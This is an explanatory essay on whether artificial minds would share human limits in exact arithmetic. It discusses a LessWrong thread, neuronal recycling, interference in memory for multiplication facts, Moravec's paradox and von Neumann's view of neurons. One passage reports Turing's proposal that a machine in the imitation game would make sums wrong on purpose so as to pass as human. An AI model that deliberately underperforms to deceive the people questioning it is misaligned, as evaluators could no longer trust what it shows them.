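# Whether artificial minds would share the cognitive limits of human beings

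## The question and four ways to explain a mental limit

Human minds have measurable limits. People can keep only a few pieces of information in mind at once, and they need years of schooling to do sums that a pocket calculator does instantly. Whether an artificial mind would share these limits is a question for psychology and computer science as much as for philosophy, and the answer depends on what causes the limits in people. Arithmetic is a convenient test case because everyone agrees on the right answers and engineers fully understand how a machine can reach them.

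*Could a digital intelligence be bad at math?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, presents a puzzle about arithmetic. A hobbyist can build a basic calculating circuit in a weekend, but children commonly spend years learning the same operations and, as adults, still calculate slowly and make frequent mistakes.

Addition requires little machinery. A circuit adds two binary numbers column by column. In each column it takes the two digits and the carry from the column before, each of them 0 or 1. It writes a 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and it carries a 1 if at least two are. Five elementary logic gates do this for one column, so a chain of 160 gates adds any two numbers below about four billion. The human brain has tens of billions of nerve cells and several hundred trillion connections between them, according to *Efficient Coding and Energy Efficiency Are Promoted by Balanced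 Excitatory and Inhibitory Synaptic Currents in Neuronal Network*. A shortage of parts can hardly explain why people find addition hard.

The post claims that the difficulty is "almost certainly unrelated" to the fact that brains compute with nerve cells instead of transistors. It attributes the difficulty to the way people seem to do arithmetic, which is by repurposing visual and verbal abilities. Its evidence is personal experience and what it calls a cursory look at the literature, which is far too little to support "almost certainly." The post also suggests that forcing new material into an old framework may be typical of learning in general. If so, a digital mind that began with skills unrelated to mathematics might end up with arithmetic as slow and convoluted as a person's.

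Seventy-odd years ago, people usually expected the reverse. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator questions hidden players by teleprinter and tries to tell the machine from the human being. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considers the objection that the interrogator need only set a few sums, since the machine "would be unmasked because of its deadly accuracy". Slow and inaccurate arithmetic would at once give away a man who posed as a machine. Turing replied that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose. One of his sample exchanges shows how such a mistake might look. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the player pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens to the hundreds produces the player's answer, though Turing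 does not comment on the error.

A machine of that kind computes the right answer and then alters it, whereas the LessWrong post describes a machine that never computes the right answer at all. Turing's paper also allows for this second case. It distinguishes "errors of functioning", in which a physical fault makes a machine behave differently from its design, from "errors of conclusion", in which the machine works as designed but outputs something false. If a mind that had learned arithmetic got a sum wrong, that would be an error of conclusion, and all its transistors could be working properly. Near the end, the paper adds that learned processes do not give complete certainty of result, which is close to the post's second claim.

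### Neurons, networks and uploaded minds

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells across small junctions called synapses. When enough signals arrive together, it sends a brief electrical pulse along a fibre to further cells. An artificial neural network borrows little more than this outline. Its units are steps in a computer program. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products, and passes on a result that depends on the total. A unit with inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and in the simplest version it outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. If all three weights are 1 and the threshold is 2, the unit computes the carry in the adding circuit described above.

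Large networks have billions of weights, which a training program sets automatically. The program starts with random weights, feeds the network an example, and measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then works backwards through the layers of units to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error (this step is called backpropagation), shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to the next example. The procedure accepts any weights that lower the error, even if the resulting method isn't the shortest or cleanest, so the post's second claim deserves to be taken seriously.

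*The New Associationism* (2026) points out that recent successes have come from many-layered networks trained by backpropagation, typically in specific forms such as the transformer. In a transformer, each position in a sequence draws on earlier positions, in proportions that the network computes afresh for every input. This operation is called attention. Most language models are transformers trained to predict text. They read and write text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or groups of digits, so the number 34957 might reach the network as 349 followed by 57.

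To produce one token, the computer running a language model multiplies and adds billions of times, almost without error. That accuracy does not automatically carry over to the sums the model writes in its text. Hobson, a commenter on LessWrong, observed that ChatGPT used billions of operations to do basic arithmetic mostly correctly. "Mostly" describes an early stage of these systems, but even a model that made no errors would use billions of operations for a simple sum.

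To make an uploaded mind, engineers would record the structure of one person's brain rather than train a network from random weights. They would then simulate that brain on a computer in enough detail for the simulation to behave as the person would. Nobody has done this for a human being. Uploading matters here because it would change the physical parts of a mind and leave nearly everything else the same.

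### What the commenters disagreed about

The comments under the LessWrong post predate today's language models, and their examples are more dated than their arguments. Their standard example is the recurrent neural network, which reads its input one item at a time and carries a running summary forward, and they present attention as new.

One commenter denied that people are bad at mathematics, arguing that they can throw a ball through a hoop and that only the part they find hard gets called "math". Another answered that the post was about exact arithmetic, and that people do poorly at addition even in a form that ought to suit them. According to this commenter, who cited no particular experiment, people asked to draw a line as long as two shorter lines combined need a great deal of training and still miss by a few percent. A third doubted that throwing a ball involves mathematics any more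 than reading a sentence does. The first objection changes the subject, but it contains the useful point that nothing in mathematics itself makes multiplication hard and throwing a ball easy.

The commenter who had raised the ball-throwing example argued that evolution mostly determines which mental tasks humans find easy or hard, and that because people design machines, what is hard for a machine would depend only on the complexity of the algorithm and the available processing power. The reply was that most progress in AI came from neural networks, which resemble brains in their strengths and weaknesses, so poor arithmetic might be a limit of "our type of intelligence" that is unrelated to what our ancestors needed.

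Both sides then cited recurrent networks. One participant pointed out that researchers used addition as a standard challenge for these networks because they did so badly at it. Another agreed that they had trouble learning addition but maintained that they could end up far better at it than people. Human beings, this participant added, could probably improve as much over evolutionary time if they had ever been under pressure to calculate. The reply was that the networks had first needed a good deal of engineering, and that the best of them should be compared with human savants, the rare people who do enormous sums in their heads. The post's author welcomed the example, arguing that savants have the same kind of neurons as everyone else and plausibly use much better algorithms, so neurons cannot be what holds other people back. This argument is stronger than any in the post, although nobody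 in the thread offered evidence of how savants calculate.

Other commenters asked which kind of artificial mind was meant. An uploaded human being might be completely bad at mathematics, while a program able to read and rewrite its own code would be more like a programmer with a calculator. Several thought the problem was pointless, because anyone could connect the machine to a calculator.

Much of this disagreement comes from people having different causes in mind. Someone who attributes a mental limit to evolution and someone who attributes it to neural networks in general will make opposite predictions about whether a trained machine would share it, even though both can cite the same evidence, such as a schoolchild who learns slowly.

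### Four explanations and how to test them

Four kinds of cause could explain a mental limit. At least in principle, we can test for each one by changing the suspected factor, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the limit changes.

A **substrate explanation** traces the limit to what the physical parts cannot do. The substrate is whatever carries out the computation, such as neurons or transistors. Testing the explanation means replacing the parts while keeping the mind's organisation and everything it has learned. Computers illustrate the idea. Turing noted that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, planned in the nineteenth century as a machine of wheels and cards, would have been about a hundred times slower than the electronic machine at Manchester but belonged to the same class of universal computers. With enough storage, replacing wheels with electronics changes the speed but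 not the range of possible calculations. For human arithmetic, the corresponding experiment is an uploaded mind, which nobody can yet run. An easier test, which can refute the explanation but not confirm it, is to look for a brain made of the same parts that lacks the limit. Savants are such a case if their neurons are ordinary, and one would be enough to show that neurons do not prevent fast and accurate calculation.

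An **evolutionary explanation** traces the limit to what natural selection did or did not favour. One commenter on the LessWrong post noted that arithmetic with numbers of more than two or three digits has affected anyone's survival only in recent generations. The experiment here would keep the kind of neuron and the schooling the same and give people who calculate well more offspring for a few thousand generations. This can't be done with people, but designers of machines do something similar all the time. Turing suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, and compared the process to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment replaces natural selection. Unlike evolution, an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it.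 If the limit exists only because selection never favoured the ability, it should be fairly easy to remove once someone tries.

Evolutionary explanations are easy to invent and hard to check. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* found that certain synapses in the brain pass on as much information as possible for the energy they use, but cautioned that this efficiency might be a coincidence and not the result of selection on energy use. It proposed comparing related species to see whether efficiency improves over evolutionary time. Claims that selection neglected an ability need at least as much caution, because almost any weakness that seems to serve no purpose could be explained that way.

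A **learning explanation** holds that the system could contain a good method, but its way of learning fails to find it. Researchers can test this by keeping the network's size and parts fixed while changing the training examples, their order, or the training procedure. In an artificial network, they can also write a correct adding method directly into the weights. If the network then adds without error, its capacity was never the obstacle. The post's second claim is a learning explanation, since it attributes the limit to the skills that the learner happened to pick up first. The history of neural networks gives this type of explanation some general support. Critics doubted for decades that such networks could handle symbolic systems such as logic and grammar, but *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) argues that modern networks show abilities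 similar to those of humans. This is not a clean test, because the networks' design had changed as well as their training, but it does count against the idea that weakness with symbols is inherent to neural networks.

A **trade-off explanation** says that the limit exists because removing it would take away something worth more to any mind with finite resources. A test would hold the total energy, time and material fixed, improve the weak ability, and look for a loss elsewhere. The explanation is a good one if the loss appears in every design tried. The evidence for single cells is fairly direct. From recordings in the eyes of flies, *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* concludes that more reliable and faster neurons would probably use more energy. It also cites a comparison of two kinds of cell in the guinea pig's retina, in which the kind that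 transmits more information per second also uses more energy per unit of information. *Less is More* (2025) extends the idea to thinking as a whole, arguing that the brain's energy supply drastically limits working memory and the rate at which neurons fire, and that this scarcity is better regarded as a design principle that favours energy-efficient codes than as a defect. However, evidence about cells is a long way from an explanation of minds, since the energy that signals use does not by itself produce a memory that holds only a few items. The explanation seems weaker for exact addition, because the equivalent of 160 logic gates would use almost none of a brain's resources, unless connecting such a circuit to everything else the mind does would use many more.

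Comparing people with language models satisfies none of these tests. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a guide for psychologists who want to use the models in research, warns that the models see far more language than any person does and differ from brains in architecture and learning method. Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, adds that different pressures shaped the two. When a model fails at a sum that a child can do, or succeeds where every person would fail, the result does not show which of these differences mattered. Researchers learn more by comparing one network with another, because they can vary one factor at a time.

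### How two explanations can both be true

The four explanations are sometimes compatible. Biologists have long distinguished proximate causes, which explain how a trait works, from ultimate causes, which explain why it exists. Ernst Mayr drew the distinction in 1961. *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* argues that understanding behaviour requires both, and that researchers keep confusing them. Fever, for example, has both kinds of explanation. The proximate explanation describes the mechanisms that detect an infection and raise the body's temperature, and the ultimate explanation describes the evolutionary advantage that fever gave to animals that had it.

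Two years after Mayr, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen refined the scheme into four questions. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) arranges them in a square. The two proximate questions concern a trait's mechanism and its development in the individual. The two evolutionary questions concern the trait's history and how variations in it affected fitness. A substrate explanation answers the question about mechanism, at least in part, a learning explanation answers the one about development, and evolutionary explanations answer the other two. The trade-off explanation does not fit neatly into the square. In an animal, it explains why selection arrived at a particular compromise, but it applies equally to the choices of an engineer with a fixed budget, which Tinbergen's scheme does not cover.

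Some biologists would rather drop Mayr's terms. *More on how and why*, a reply to several commentaries, notes that one critic took "ultimate causation" to mean function, another history, and a third an adaptive rationale. It also argues that the terms discourage attention to the role of development in evolution. The complaint about vocabulary is fair, and Mayr himself later recommended "evolutionary explanations" instead, but it does little to weaken the distinction. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, which examines the same dispute, finds that both sides still think the two kinds of explanation are worth keeping apart.

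The distinction matters for neurons because selection shaped the parts as well as their arrangement. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* reviews evidence that evolution tends to keep the brain's energy use low, for instance by shortening its wiring. It gives the squid's giant nerve fibre as an exception, which carries signals quickly but uses orders of magnitude more energy per pulse than a typical neuron in the mammalian cortex. Pulses in some mammalian neurons are about 80 percent efficient, against 25 percent in the squid, and *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* estimates that the energy saved lets the cortex sustain an average of 6.8 pulses per neuron per second instead of 4. The speed and energy use of a neuron are therefore partly results of selection. Saying that people think slowly because neurons are slow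 may thus describe the same fact as saying that they think slowly because selection favoured energy-saving neurons over fast ones.

It can still be hard to tell which kind of ultimate cause produced a limit. In the debate around *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, another LessWrong post, one side regards the brain as inefficient hardware running a "kludgy mess of spaghetti-code". This is an evolutionary explanation, because selection patches things together and never starts again from scratch. The other side accepts that the brain is a million times slower than digital computers but holds that its low speed is probably efficient. On that view, the slowness is a trade-off, and other designs would face a similar one.

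The proximate cause of a limit has more immediate consequences for an artificial mind than the evolutionary cause. If neurons are too slow for some task, a mind on silicon escapes the limit, whatever made neurons slow. If the limit comes from how the human brain is organised, an uploaded mind inherits it without having evolved, because copying preserves what selection produced. *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) does not draw this distinction. It attributes underdeveloped abstract calculation and a small working memory to biological evolution and the brain's tight energy supply together, and it concludes that copying the brain faithfully has little value. That conclusion may well be right, but it would matter a great deal to an uploaded mind whether its weak arithmetic came from a shortage of energy, which a computer does not share, or from the brain's organisation, which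 the copy reproduces.

### The design space of minds and the word "constrain"

People cannot settle the question by examining themselves, because they all have the same kind of neurons, share an evolutionary past, and learn as children. They hardly ever have one of these features without the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, makes a broader point in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. Human beings occupy a tiny dot in the design space of all possible minds, because a species that reproduces sexually cannot vary much in its basic construction. Yudkowsky draws a region of improved human minds around the dot, and a larger region around that for whatever those minds might grow into. Everything else lies outside, including artificial minds that may resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia.

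The essay supports its warning against generalisation by counting the minds whose makeup can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion of them, so a statement about all minds has that many chances to be false, and a statement that some mind has a given property has as many chances to be true. This is a sound caution, but a large number of cases does not guarantee an exception, because logic may rule one out. There are infinitely many even numbers, for example, and none of them is odd. Yudkowsky allows for this by speaking of "logically consistent" properties. The count also does not show which minds anyone will build, and engineers may spend a long time working within a small part of that range.

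So the claim that some human limit would "constrain" artificial minds can mean very different things. In descending order of strength, it can mean that:

1. no mind of any design can escape the limit;
2. no mind on a given substrate can escape it;
3. a given training method does not reach beyond it;
4. the limit is a default that designers can remove.

A claim about every mind needs a proof, or at least a law of physics, to support it, and some claims have one. Turing put the storage capacity of the Manchester computer at about 165,000 binary digits, which is enough to tell apart the whole numbers of up to roughly 50,000 decimal digits. No program could have made that store distinguish more numbers than it had states, and the same holds for any brain or machine with a finite memory. But people begin to fail far below this kind of limit, as Turing's witness did when he failed to add two five-digit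 numbers correctly.

The speed of nerve signals is an example of a limit tied to one substrate. Human nerves conduct at up to about 120 metres per second. *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* compares this with electronic signals, which travel at close to the speed of light. Education cannot make a living nerve conduct much faster, but this limit may have little to do with arithmetic. Even at a hundredth of the top nerve speed, a signal crosses fifteen centimetres of brain in an eighth of a second, so the witness's thirty-second pause leaves time for 240 such crossings to deal with five columns of digits.

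Limits of a training method are harder to establish, because a failure to learn shows only that one procedure failed with one set of examples. The recurrent networks in the LessWrong thread illustrate this. Someone who trained an arbitrary one on addition in 1990 and saw it fail could have wrongly concluded that the failure applied to neural networks in general.

Most of the impatient commenters had the weakest claim in mind. One of them argued that if somebody builds an artificial mind with poor arithmetic and does not keep the research secret, somebody else can build a version without the flaw or give the machine direct access to a calculator. The reply was that people have calculators too, so the machine gains nothing except perhaps a faster connection. But a program can read from and write to a calculating module directly, while people have no such access to their own neurons, and a calculator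 built in this way would for practical purposes be part of the mind that uses it. Such a mind might still not understand how the sums are done, just as a person using a calculator need not know how to carry a 1.

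## Why exact arithmetic is hard for people

Estimating is the fastest way for people to work with quantities and needs no schooling, but it does not give exact answers. For an exact answer, people have to count, recall a fact they have learned, or work through a written method, and each of these is prone to different errors.

### Estimating

The number sense is the approximate feeling for quantity that people share with many animals. An adult who sees two clouds of dots too briefly to count them can usually tell which has more. How easy this is depends on the ratio between the two numbers, a pattern called Weber's law. Cantlon (2013), in *Math, Monkeys, and the Developing Brain*, gives the example of someone who chooses correctly between 45 and 70 about 80 percent of the time but does no better than chance between 45 and 50. The usual explanation is that the brain represents numbers with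 noise that grows as the numbers get larger. Its estimates for 45 dots overlap heavily with those for 50 and much less with those for 70.

Monkeys show the same pattern. Cantlon and a colleague had monkeys and adult humans touch whichever array had fewer dots, and as the ratio between the arrays approached 1, accuracy fell in the same way for both. Dehaene (2001) reports in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Numeracy* that infants can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12. The number sense also affects how adults handle written numerals. They take longer to pick the larger number when comparing 8 and 9 than when comparing 1 and 9, even though each numeral stands for an exact number.

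Animals can add in this approximate way, but the result is no more exact than the quantities they add. For a pigeon, 5 plus 5 makes about 10, which may mean 9 or 11. Practice doesn't seem to help. Cantlon describes two monkeys that worked on 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and 4 + 4 for three years without improving, whereas people get better at a sum the more often they do it. Cantlon thinks this is because memorising a sum requires distinct symbols for the numbers, which monkeys lack.

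### Counting and remembering

Children's first exact method is counting. To add 2 and 4, a young child puts up two fingers, then four more, and counts them all. *The Number Sense* (Dehaene, 1997) describes how children shorten this without instruction until they count on from the larger number ("four, five, six"). Response times show that they also do this silently, since a seven-year-old takes about 0.4 seconds longer for each unit of the smaller number. Counting is exact, but it becomes too slow to be practical as numbers grow. At that speed, a child counting 47 groups of 38 would need about twelve minutes.

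In 1972 the psychologists Guy Groen and John Parkman found that college students also slowed down as the smaller number grew, but by only 0.02 seconds per unit, which is faster than anyone can count. They suggested that students remembered the answer 95 percent of the time and counted at a child's speed the other 5 percent, which would produce the observed average. Other researchers ruled this out when they found that multiplying two digits takes about as long as adding them. If students had counted even occasionally, multiplication would have been much slower. Psychologists now agree that adults mostly retrieve such answers from a memorised table.

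People are surprisingly bad at exact arithmetic. Dehaene puts typical error rates for single-digit multiplication at 10 to 15 percent, and at 25 percent or more for the hardest cases, such as 8 × 7. More recently, *Arithmetic on Your Phone* (Zimmerman, Shalom and colleagues, 2016) analysed more than 90,000 problems that 513 people solved in a free mobile calculating game during the two weeks after its release. Multiplying two different digits and typing the answer took about 2.4 seconds plus 0.035 seconds for each unit of the product, or 2.6 seconds for 2 × 3 and 4.4 seconds for 7 × 8. The error rate was about 3 percent for 2 × 3 and 13 percent for 7 × 8. These players had chosen to do sums for fun, so other adults are unlikely to do much better under similar time pressure.

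### Working out 47 × 38

The written method breaks a large multiplication into facts small enough to remember. Someone who uses it without paper also has to keep in mind the intermediate results they would otherwise write down. The table shows which of these results they still need to hold after each step, excluding the two numbers being multiplied.

| Step | Calculation | Results to hold | How many |
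|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 8 = 56 | digit 6, carry 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 × 8 = 32 | digit 6, carry 5, product 32 | 3 |
| 3 | 32 + 5 = 37 | first row 376 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 × 3 = 21 | 376, digit 1, carry 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 376, digit 1, carry 2, product 12 | 4 |
| 6 | 12 + 2 = 14 | 376, second row 1410 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 376, 1410, answer so far 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 + 1 = 8 | 376, 1410, answer so far 86 | 3 |
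| 9 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 376, 1410, answer so far 786 | 3 |
| 10 | bring down the 1 | answer 1786 | 1 |

The number of results to remember peaks at four in step 5. Only two remain after step 6, but they have seven digits between them. The person must also keep track of which column comes next and, unless the question is in view, remember 47 and 38. All this competes for space in working memory, the small short-term store that people use while they think, and each new step requires another fact from long-term memory.

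Moderate error rates add up over so many steps. According to the formula from the phone game, people get the four products in the table wrong about 13, 8, 6 and 4 percent of the time. If these errors are independent, at least one product will be wrong in 28 percent of attempts, not counting mistakes in carrying or adding.

People can choose a different method, however. Someone who notices that 38 is 40 minus 2 can work out 47 × 40 = 1880 and subtract 94. This requires only the products of 4 and 2 with the digits of 47. According to the same data, the chance of a wrong product is then 18 percent, though the subtraction can also go wrong. Dehaene reports that most adults admit to using such methods even for single digits, for example by computing 9 × 7 as 70 minus 7. So the difficulty depends partly on how people have learned to use their limited memory.

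### Why the wrong answers come from the table

A child has only 36 multiplication facts to learn, leaving out multiplication by 0 and 1 and counting 6 × 9 and 9 × 6 as one fact. Children find these hard, though at the same age they pick up a dozen new words a day without effort. Dehaene explains the difference by rewriting arithmetic facts as entries in an address book, with a name for each digit: Albert for 1, Bruno for 2, Charlie for 3, and so on. 3 + 4 = 7 becomes "Charlie David lives on George Avenue", and 3 × 4 = 12 becomes "Charlie David works on Albert Bruno Avenue". A few dozen entries like these, all using the same handful of names, would be very hard for a person to learn, but an electronic organiser could store them in less than a kilobyte.

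An electronic organiser has an advantage over human memory because it keeps each entry in a separate place. Human memory is associative, so a cue activates everything linked to it, in proportion to the strength of the links. The problem 6 × 7 activates 42, but it shares a 6 with 6 × 8 and a 7 with 5 × 7, so 48 and 35 become active too. These answers compete, and people sometimes recall the wrong one. Psychologists call this kind of error interference.

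If that is right, mistakes should usually be correct answers to neighbouring problems. People who get 7 × 8 wrong do tend to answer 48, 54 or 63, and almost never 55, which is closer. In the phone game, Zimmerman and colleagues found that 43 percent of multiplication errors were the answer to a problem one step away in the table (28, 30, 40 or 42 for 7 × 5). The four numbers closest to the correct product (33, 34, 36 and 37 for 7 × 5) came up far less often.

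These errors alone don't prove interference. Someone who worked out 7 × 8 by adding up eights and lost count by one would also answer 48. The slow responses could come from lack of practice, since textbooks give children far more practice multiplying by 2 and 3 than by 7, 8 or 9. *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* notes that the causes of the slowdown with larger digits are still in dispute.

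Better evidence comes from tasks that require no calculation. In one, people see two digits, such as 7 and 6, and then decide whether a third number matches either of them. They take longer to reject 42 than 45, which suggests that seeing the digits activates their product in memory even when the task doesn't require it. Children also show interference. When pupils who can already add begin to learn multiplication, their addition temporarily slows down and they start making errors such as 2 + 3 = 6. Poor practice would not explain why learning multiplication disrupts addition.

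The interference extends to larger problems. Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi (2025), in *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network in the solution of complex multiplication*, gave 32 students 106 problems such as 3 × 17 and counted how many single-digit multiplications share a digit with each problem, either in the question or in the answer. The higher this count, the slower and less accurate the students were. After controlling for the size of the product, the count explained 37 percent of the variation in speed between problems. This fell to 14 percent when multiples of 10 and 11, which people can solve by a simple rule, were left out. The smaller figure is fairer, and it is still larger than the 8 percent that the size of the product explained in the same set.

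### The evolutionary argument

None of this explains why people should have to rely on such an unsuitable memory. The evolutionary explanation of poor arithmetic starts further back:

1. Natural selection improves a skill only if differences in it affected how many offspring people had.
2. Differences in the ability to do exact sums with large numbers had no such effect during nearly all of human evolution.
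3. Selection therefore produced no circuit dedicated to exact arithmetic.
4. People who learn arithmetic have to assemble the skill from circuits with other uses.

Dehaene argues that mathematics developed within a few thousand years, far too quickly for the brain to change with it, so children learn it with brains that evolved for survival on the African savanna. He adds that, apart from the number sense, the brain probably has no "arithmetical unit" and relies on slow, indirect alternatives.

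Parts of the human cortex specialise in reading and arithmetic, although both were invented too recently to have influenced human evolution. *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps* (Dehaene and Cohen, 2007) explains this with the hypothesis of neuronal recycling, in which learning takes over a circuit that evolved for a related purpose and that still limits what people can easily learn. According to *Dehaene's First Law*, a short statement of the idea on the website Edge, the difficulty of a new skill depends on how far it is from the circuit's older function.

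One part of the recycling hypothesis is close to a definition. When a referee asked for a cultural invention that does not depend on recycling, *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception* answered that there can be none, since all such inventions go beyond what people inherited. No experiment could refute that claim, but experiments can test the prediction that older brain circuits restrict how people learn, so that major inventions involve similar brain areas and similar difficulties across cultures.

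There is some evidence that people borrow from language when they do arithmetic, as the LessWrong post suggested. People sometimes answer 5 × 6 with 56, as if reading the two digits aloud. In Spanish, "six times four is twenty-four" rhymes, but "four times six is twenty-four" does not. Zimmerman and colleagues found that their mostly Argentine players were significantly faster in the rhyming order at three of the four multiplications of this kind, but acknowledged that the repeated digit, rather than the rhyme, may have helped.

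The link with language is complicated. Dehaene describes an Italian colleague who still muttered numbers in Italian after more than twenty years in the United States. Yet *Arithmetic in two languages* found that bilingual adults judging whether a product was correct were on average 40 milliseconds slower in the language they had learned multiplication in. If people stored the multiplication table only as a string of words in that language, they should have been faster in it.

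### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already match adults at tasks such as checkers, while programmers could barely give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find hard are often easy to program, and vice versa. The usual explanation is that natural selection has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless, but has had little time to refine abstract reasoning, which feels hard even when the computation is trivial.

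Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, pictures human abilities as a landscape with arithmetic in the lowlands and hand-eye coordination among the peaks. Moravec estimates that a computer would need about 100 trillion instructions per second to do the work of a whole brain, but that a person carries out arbitrary calculations at less than one instruction per second. Both figures are rough, and the larger one extrapolates from the retina to the whole brain. Even if it were a million times too high, people would use only a tiny fraction of their computing power to do a sum.

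Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, suggests that much of the rest gets in the way. A clerk recognises digits as earlier people recognised berries and handles a pencil as they handled a hunting stick, but paperwork uses these skills in an unusually narrow and unforgiving way. A gatherer can drop a berry with little harm, but missing one digit may ruin the whole calculation. The alertness to sounds and smells that once kept people alive now distracts the clerk. Moravec offers no experiment in support, but the table for 47 × 38 makes the idea plausible, because a moment's distraction at step 5 could lose any of four results. Distraction is a different cause from interference between stored facts, and both could affect the same sum.

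Like the adding circuit, the paradox shows that how hard people find a task is poor evidence of how much computation it requires. The evolutionary interpretation of the paradox is a stronger claim and depends on the premises above.

### Do the premises hold?

Natural selection directly improves a skill only when differences in that skill affect reproduction. But people can be good at a skill that was never selected for, such as reading. The alphabet is about 4,000 years old, and until recently only a small fraction of people could read. Yet *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* notes that reading becomes as effortless and automatic as recognising faces. A lack of selection is therefore not enough to make a skill slow and unreliable.

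A defender of recycling can reply that reading is close to something the brain already did well. This would be circular if the only evidence of closeness were that people find reading easy, but there is independent evidence. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* examined monkeys that had never learned to read and concluded that a region of their visual cortex could serve as a starting point for processing written words. Neurons there respond to complex shapes and keep responding when the size or position changes, which is what a reader needs to recognise a word in different places on a page. Exact arithmetic is a worse fit for the brain's existing abilities. The number sense treats 49 and 50 as nearly the same, and associative memory links 6 × 7 to 6 × 8, but an exact calculation has to keep them apart. Evolution selected for neither reading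 nor arithmetic, so this difference in fit probably explains the gap between them better than the absence of selection does.

The claim that exact sums made no difference to reproduction is harder to check, because nobody can measure whether Stone Age people who calculated well had more children. People have kept tallies on sticks and bones for about 30,000 years, as Cantlon mentions, so exact quantities must have mattered to someone. But a tally records a number so that nobody has to remember it, and keeping one requires no multiplication. Being able to multiply two-digit numbers probably rarely determined who survived.

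In *Math and the Caveman Imagination*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis grants that advanced mathematics was useless to early humans but argues that this does not explain why people find it hard. Early humans also had no need to read novels or tell jokes, yet people find both easy and pleasant. Three-dimensional geometry would probably have been useful, but it is hard, as are mental rotation and remembering things accurately.

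These examples don't refute the premises. Selection could improve only skills that matter and still leave many useful skills poor, because the right mutations never occurred or did more harm than good. And a novel draws on language and an interest in other people, for which selection may well have been strong. But anyone who replies this way accepts Davis's main point, because the reply explains the ease of novels by the circuits that readers use, not by whether novels were useful on the savanna. Davis concludes that nobody can explain why one mental task is harder than another without knowing how the mind does each of them. Researchers now have some of that knowledge for arithmetic, since the errors people make with 7 × 8 reveal a good deal about how they retrieve the answer.

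In *Is There Really an Evolved Capacity for Number?*, Núñez rejects the common view that people and animals share an evolved capacity for number. He argues that evolution gave them only an ability to discriminate quantities, which he calls "quantical", and that exact, symbolic numbers come from culture. Animals can tell seven from eight only some of the time, even though the two numbers are always different. Núñez compares arithmetic with snowboarding, which requires an evolved sense of balance but is not itself an evolved ability. Even the most successful animal, a chimpanzee named Sheba, needed many years of training to learn sums with the digits 1, 2 and 3. *The Enculturated Move From Proto-Arithmetic to Arithmetic* likewise argues that inborn systems cannot be the whole explanation, because numerical ability varies greatly between cultures.

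Dehaene gives the number sense a larger role, and studies of children lend this some support. Cantlon reports that four-year-olds who could count to 20 gave answers around 20 when briefly shown 20 dots, while those who could not yet count that far answered at random. New number words thus seem to connect with the number sense as soon as children learn them. Núñez could accept this, because beginners on a snowboard also use their sense of balance from the first day. The evolutionary argument depends little on who is right, because neither Dehaene nor Núñez believes that people are born with a circuit for exact sums. If Núñez is correct, they do not have even a rough one.

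The argument is weak where it moves from "no dedicated circuit" to "bad at arithmetic." The lack of a circuit explains why people have to build the skill from other parts, but not how well those parts will perform. *Sequential Neural Processes in Abacus Mental Addition* studied an expert who had trained for years to calculate on an imagined abacus and could add multi-digit numbers quickly and accurately. The expert's brain activity covered more of the areas for vision and movement than it does in ordinary mental arithmetic. One expert is a small sample, but this person had the same evolutionary history as everyone else and had built a much better substitute for the missing circuit than most people have.

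People are poor at exact arithmetic largely because they rely on associative memory. Dehaene argues that this kind of memory evolved because it is useful for other tasks: someone who meets a tiger should quickly recall what they know about lions. If so, people confuse 7 × 8 with 6 × 8 because of a trait that selection favoured, and an artificial mind that needed to connect related memories in the same way might confuse them too.

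## Whether neurons are the obstacle

Associative memory explains many of the wrong answers people give, but memory depends on nerve cells. If the cells are too slow or too inaccurate for exact calculation, a different evolutionary past or better schooling would have made little difference. The mathematician John von Neumann, who set out the basic design of most modern computers, made the most careful case for this kind of view in his last lectures, published after his death as *The Computer & the Brain* (von Neumann, 1958). The lectures compare nerve cells with the vacuum tubes and transistors of the time. Von Neumann wanted to explain how the brain works, but his argument also applies to why people struggle with sums.

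### Slow parts and growing errors

A neuron that has just fired needs time to recover before it responds normally to another signal. Von Neumann put the full cycle of firing and recovery at about 15 thousandths of a second, or fewer than a hundred cycles per second. The electronic parts of the 1950s were already 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

Neurons are also imprecise. In many nerves, the strength of a stimulus determines how often the cell fires, usually between 50 and 200 times a second. The receiving cells need about 100 pulses to measure this rate to one part in 100, which takes between half a second and two seconds. Each further decimal place requires ten times as many pulses, although these can be spread across several nerve fibres carrying the same message. Von Neumann concluded that the nervous system computes with only two or three decimal digits, while the computers of his day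 used ten or twelve.

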